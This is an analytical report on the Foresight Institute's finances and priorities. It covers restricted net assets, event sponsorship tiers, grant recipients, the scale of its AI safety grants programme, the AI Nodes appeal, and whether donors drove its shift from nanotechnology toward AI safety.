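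These restrictions are the main reason the institute could not freely spend its $5.6 million surplus. A charity generally records an unconditional gift as income all at once, even if it will spend the money over several years. Restricted net assets grew by $3.8 million in 2024, from $412,722 at the start of the year, and unrestricted net assets grew by $2.1 million. Together these increases slightly exceed the surplus on the tax return because the audited accounts also include $256,150 in gains on investments the institute had not sold.

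The institute's cash grew by just $13,107 during the year because much of the surplus was not cash. The institute had received cryptocurrency, bought investments and recorded about $1.05 million that others had yet to pay.

The institute calculated that it had $1,595,976 available for general spending over the following year by adding up its cash, investments and money owed to it, then subtracting all restricted funds. At its 2024 rate of spending, that would last about five months. This is a cautious estimate because it excludes the institute's cryptocurrency. Including it brings the figure to $4.63 million, or almost fifteen months of spending, although the institute would first have to sell the cryptocurrency at whatever price it could get.

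The institute could keep going for longer than these figures show, because restricted gifts pay for much of its work. In 2024 it used $3,310,257 of restricted money, equal to 88% of its total spending. That was about $200,000 more than it spent on programmes, so some of it probably also covered administration or fundraising.

### Events, sponsors and smaller donors

The institute's events brought in $580,641 in 2024, according to its audited accounts, which do not separate ticket sales from sponsorship. It spent $610,730 on them, so they lost about $30,000 before staff costs and, like the public conference of 1992, needed other money to cover their costs. The largest events are the Vision Weekends, the institute's general conferences. It planned three of them for 2026.

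The institute reported almost no fee income in 2021 and 2022. It may have held fewer events because of the pandemic, or it may have reported some fees as donations.

Companies can sponsor a Vision Weekend at four levels, from $10,000 to $25,000. The $10,000 level includes one ticket, a logo in publicity and access to private events with speakers, grantees and fellows. A $15,000 sponsor can also give a presentation, and a $20,000 sponsor also gets a second ticket and arranged one-to-one meetings. A $25,000 sponsor gets three tickets and helps to plan a series of talks. The same prices apply to the smaller technical workshops, but a sponsor must pay at least $20,000 to give a presentation there.

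Donors can also fund particular prizes. The institute asks for $10,000 for a project competition at one event, or $50,000 for competitions at five events over a year. It also seeks support for its annual Meme Prize, which has a $10,000 award pool and attracted nearly 400 entries in 2025.

Individual donors start to receive benefits at $240, roughly what Senior Associates pledged each year in the 1990s, not adjusted for inflation. At this level they can join an online seminar group with talks by scientists and entrepreneurs. Donors who give $10,000 can also attend a workshop and join a "Personal Longevity Group" on extending their own lives. Those who give $30,000 can work with the institute's staff to support projects they choose.

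The institute does not publish how many donors give at each level. The cryptocurrency it received in 2024 was worth almost as much as 19,000 gifts of $240. The institute spent $179,559 on fundraising that year, compared with $1,631 in 2013.

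## How funding and priorities influenced each other

The Foresight Institute spent $166,908 on its programmes in 2013 and about $3.1 million in 2024. Nearly half of the 2024 money went to AI safety, which was not among the programmes the institute described in its 2013 return. How much donors caused this change is debatable, because the institute had held meetings on AI since 2017, several years before the large gifts began.

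### Programmes in 2013 and 2024

In 2013, the Foresight Institute spent $79,091 on conferences and education. The main event was a technical conference where several dozen scientists and technologists spoke about nanotechnology. Another $44,036 paid for policy work, including membership of a US advisory group to the International Organization for Standardization's nanotechnology committee. Prizes cost $22,528. The tax return does not describe the remaining $21,253 of programme spending.

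Seven researchers, three in the United States and four in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, received a total of $21,001 in prize money that year. The prizes were for past research and came without conditions. The institute gave no grants for new research.

The 2024 figures in the table come from the audited accounts of the Foresight Institute.

| Programme spending | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences, education and events | $79,091 | $610,730 |
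| Policy | $44,036 | no separate figure |
| Prizes and awards | $22,528 | $32,520 |
| AI safety | no separate figure | $1,482,306 |
| Other, including staff costs in 2024 | $21,253 | $984,066 |
| **Total** | **$166,908** | **$3,109,622** |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the 2013 return spread pay and office costs across the programmes. Spending on prizes rose by 44%, slightly more than US consumer prices, while its share of programme spending fell from 13% to 1%. The 2024 awards also included the Norm Hardy Prize for computer security, so spending on the nanotechnology prizes alone may not have kept up with inflation.

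Nanotechnology remained part of the institute's work. The 2024 return lists the Feynman Prizes and includes molecular machines among the subjects of that year's technical workshops, along with longevity, computing, neurotechnology and space.

The biggest change was that the institute began paying other people to do research. Siviq lists the 11 US organisations that received grants in 2024.

| Recipient | Amount |
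|---|---|
| Empiriqal | $145,419 |
| FAR AI | $107,110 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $100,000 |
| Midfield Security | $90,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | $77,116 |
| MATS Research | $70,000 |
| Ashgro | $59,200 |
| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $50,000 |
| Neurotrust | $50,000 |
| Open Collective Foundation | $20,000 |
| Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints | $10,000 |

FAR AI does research on AI safety, MATS Research trains people to enter the field, and Convergence Analysis studies the risks of advanced AI. Ashgro and the Open Collective Foundation receive money on behalf of smaller projects, so the return does not show which projects got the money. The institute described the last two grants in the table as "general purpose" and the other nine as research grants, and did not explain why it gave money to a church.

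The return does not list which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania received the $100,000. The institute has funded a project by Konrad Kording of that university and Ed Boyden of MIT to simulate the brain of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, and the grant may have been for that. None of the 11 recipients is clearly a nanotechnology organisation.

### The AI safety grants programme

Most of this money came from a regranting programme, begun in August 2023, through which the institute raises money from donors and passes it on to researchers. When it opened applications, the institute had already "received funding" for three areas of work, according to *Foresight AI Safety Grant Computer Security Prize Launch*. In a later appeal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, the institute said the programme already had a dedicated recurring donation of about $1 million a year, but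 did not name the donor.

One of the three areas is neurotechnology, including whole brain emulation. The idea is that software copied from a human brain might inherit human values, and that faster research could produce it before a dangerous AI arrives. The institute also funds cheaper "lo-fi" versions, such as training a model of an animal on video of its whole life without scanning its brain.

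The other two original areas are computer security for AI systems and ways for many AIs and humans to interact without collusion or deception. In late 2024 the institute added a fourth area, using AI to automate research and forecasting, according to its *New funding category open in Foresight's AI Safety Grants* (2024).

Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) excludes general research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The institute excluded this research because, it said, many other funders already supported it. The programme also excludes projects outside AI safety, such as nanotechnology work unrelated to AI.

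Grants in 2025 typically ranged from $10,000 to more than $300,000. Staff check whether proposals fit the programme, then send promising ones to technical advisers, and may interview applicants for 15 minutes. They look for projects that could reduce existential risk from AI and produce results within one to three years, and they encourage speculative ones. The rules do not identify the advisers or the final decision-maker. When the institute posted its Manifund appeal, chief operating officer Beatrice Erkers and head of strategy Niamh Peren directed the programme together, and Peren also oversaw fundraising.

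Applicants must disclose their connections to the institute, a useful rule in a small field. The institute's list of past grantees includes Mark Miller of Agoric, a company affiliated with Dean Tribble, one of the institute's directors. The list gives no amount or date for his grant. The tax form's question about grants to directors and their families does not cover directors' colleagues.

Donors can restrict which field their money supports. In its Manifund appeal, the Foresight Institute offered to accept gifts for just one of its three areas. If a donor chose neurotechnology, for example, the institute would select the projects within that field. It planned to spend 80% of the money from the appeal on grants and 20% on running the programme.

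### How much the programme gives away

The institute has published very different figures for the programme's size. In the Manifund appeal, it planned to give about $1 million a year. By November 2024 the figure was $1.5 million to $2 million, and by May 2025 it was $4.5 million to $5.5 million. In a 2025 call for proposals, the institute wrote that it would "continue to fund" about $5 million a year, which implies it was already giving that much. On its current donation page, it reports awards of $2 million to $5 million a year since August 2023.

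The institute cannot have paid out $5 million in 2024, because its entire spending that year was $3.75 million. But some secondary records understate the size of the programme. Grantable, a grant-search service, lists 11 grants totalling $779,000 for 2024, but these cover only the US organisations in the table above. The institute also gave $596,000 abroad and $93,500 to individuals in the United States, bringing the total, including prizes, to $1,468,345. Grantable lists no grants for 2023, although the institute reported $856,909 in grants and prizes that year.

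The AI safety programme cost $1,521,588 in total in 2024, including $39,282 in management costs, according to the audited accounts. This is within the range that the institute advertised in November 2024, but about $480,000 below the $2 million minimum on its donation page.

The institute also fell short over a longer period. At $2 million a year, it would have awarded about $2.8 million from August 2023 to December 2024. Its grants and prizes for the whole of 2023 and 2024, including the seven months before the programme started, totalled $2.3 million.

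Multi-year awards might explain some of the gap. Under US accounting rules, a charity records an unconditional grant as an expense when it promises the money, even if it will pay over several years. If a payment depends on the grantee reaching a milestone, as it does for some of the institute's larger grants, the charity generally records the expense only when the grantee reaches it. If the institute had conditionally promised a third of the $1.4 million it held for AI safety at the end of 2024, its awards for the year could have reached $2 million, but its accounts mention no such promises.

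Alternatively, the institute may count money that other funders paid directly to applicants it recommended. It now offers to share strong applications with Lightcone Commons, which may fund them too, but there is no sign that it had such an arrangement in 2023 or 2024.

The higher figures are more plausible for 2025. In its December 2025 appeal, the Foresight Institute reported funding 40 projects that year. The nine research grants to US organisations in 2024 averaged about $83,000, and 40 grants of that size would total $3.3 million. They would have to average $125,000 to reach $5 million. The institute therefore probably gave less than $2 million a year at first and more in 2025, and used the later range for the whole period on its donation page.

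### The AI Nodes appeal

In November 2025 the institute announced two AI Nodes, sites in San Francisco and Berlin that would offer researchers grants, computing power and office space. It presented them as a response to the concentration of computing power, talent and decisions in a few places. Bradley Royes, the manager of the Berlin site, later marked their opening in *Today is a big day for Foresight*, calling them "physical hubs dedicated to AI for science and safety".

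The Nodes changed the terms for all grant applicants. According to Foresight Institute's *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* (2025), the institute would favour projects that used AI as their main method and people who would work at the sites, and would provide funding alone only in exceptional cases. Nanotechnology remained eligible, and the most recent call for proposals, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, includes automated nanotechnology along with brain emulation and some areas of biology. Typical grants are $30,000 to $100,000, and grantees must publish their code, data and results openly.

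Donors could give specifically to the Nodes. In 2026 the appeal had reportedly raised about $5 million towards a target of $7 million, nearly twice the institute's total spending in 2024. The current donation page gives neither figure, so it is unclear whether the total included pledges or earlier gifts.

The institute announced the plan before its public appeal in December, which suggests that it designed the programme and then looked for money, but it may have consulted large donors privately first. In the appeal, it also invited gifts for workshops, seminars, a fellowship fund and the brain emulation endowment, so donors had other choices. Once donors had paid for the Nodes, though, the institute had offices and computers to maintain, and a reason to keep raising money for AI.

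The grant pool may have shrunk as the Nodes opened. The funding directory fundsforNGOs put it at about $3 million a year in its listing for the May 2026 deadline. Granted AI's *AI Safety Grant Program*, a similar listing, gives the same total and says AI safety projects get larger grants than longevity or nanotechnology projects, but Granted AI warns that this listing may be out of date.

### AI meetings before the large gifts

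Allison Duettmann, later the chief executive, had studied AI safety for her master's degree and began hosting annual AI strategy meetings at the Foresight Institute in 2017. According to its December 2018 appeal, the institute brought together people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations. It thought groups working on AI safety did not coordinate enough, and wanted experts from different countries to know and trust each other before an emergency. From 2020 the meetings focused more on computer security and cryptography, subjects in which the institute already had a strong community.

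The institute had little money at the time, with income below $520,000 in every year from 2017 to 2020, according to ProPublica. In the 2018 appeal, it asked for $30,000 for the AI meetings and offered sponsors a place at the next one. It also asked for $50,000 for workshops on molecular machines and on using nanotechnology against pollution. AI was therefore an established interest by then, but not yet the institute's largest.

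In the same appeal, Foresight asked for $20,000 for Existential Hope, which was then just a new website. The Future of Life Institute gave the programme a $1 million grant in 2022, expanding work that Foresight had already started.

### Did donors change the institute's priorities?

One explanation is that donors' interest in AI led the institute to work on it. The timing fits this explanation, because AI safety grants began when the institute received money specifically for them. The recurring donation of about $1 million a year was larger than the institute's entire income in any year from 2010 to 2020. A gift of that size would have changed the balance of its work even if nobody there had changed their mind about what mattered. Nanotechnology had no comparable donor, and Open Philanthropy had doubted in 2015 whether faster progress in the field would be good.

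The large grants from named donors fit this explanation less well. The institute could have spent the Survival and Flourishing Fund's general-support grants on nanotechnology, and the Future of Life Institute gave mostly for Existential Hope. The money that most clearly pushed the institute towards AI came from donors whose names are not public.

The other explanation is that the institute already cared about AI and donors let it do more. The meetings from 2017 are good evidence for this, because the institute held them when it had little to spend. Further evidence is that its programme funds security, cryptography and cooperation between many AIs, which were already subjects of its workshops. A donor who only wanted more AI safety research could have supported an established alignment organisation. After giving its first ten projects $440,000, the institute also reported that they could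 have used $2.4 million and that it had turned down 12 others worth supporting. It made these claims in an appeal for money, so it had a reason to emphasise the shortage.

This explanation accounts better for the kind of AI work the institute chose than for the amount, which donors' interest explains better. In 2018 the institute asked for $30,000 for AI and $50,000 for nanotechnology workshops. Six years later it put nearly half of a $3 million programme budget into AI safety, and nothing in the 2018 request suggests it would have done so given a free choice.

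Both the institute and its donors may also have been reacting to progress in AI. In its 2025 grant rules, the institute gave "shortening AGI timelines" as the reason for its focus, meaning that it expected artificial general intelligence sooner than before. On its donation page, the institute says it has backed AI safety, open source and nanotechnology for 40 years, which makes its move into AI look smaller than the 2013 return suggests.

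The institute's unrestricted spending would be a better guide to its own priorities, but there was little of it in 2024, when restricted gifts covered 88% of its costs.

The nanotechnology prizes could have survived under either explanation. The institute may have kept them because it still values its original field. They are also good publicity, since two past winners, Fraser Stoddart and David Baker, later received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But donors' restrictions also protect the prizes. The money reserved for the Feynman Prizes at the end of 2024 would cover all the institute's awards for almost 13 years at that year's rate.
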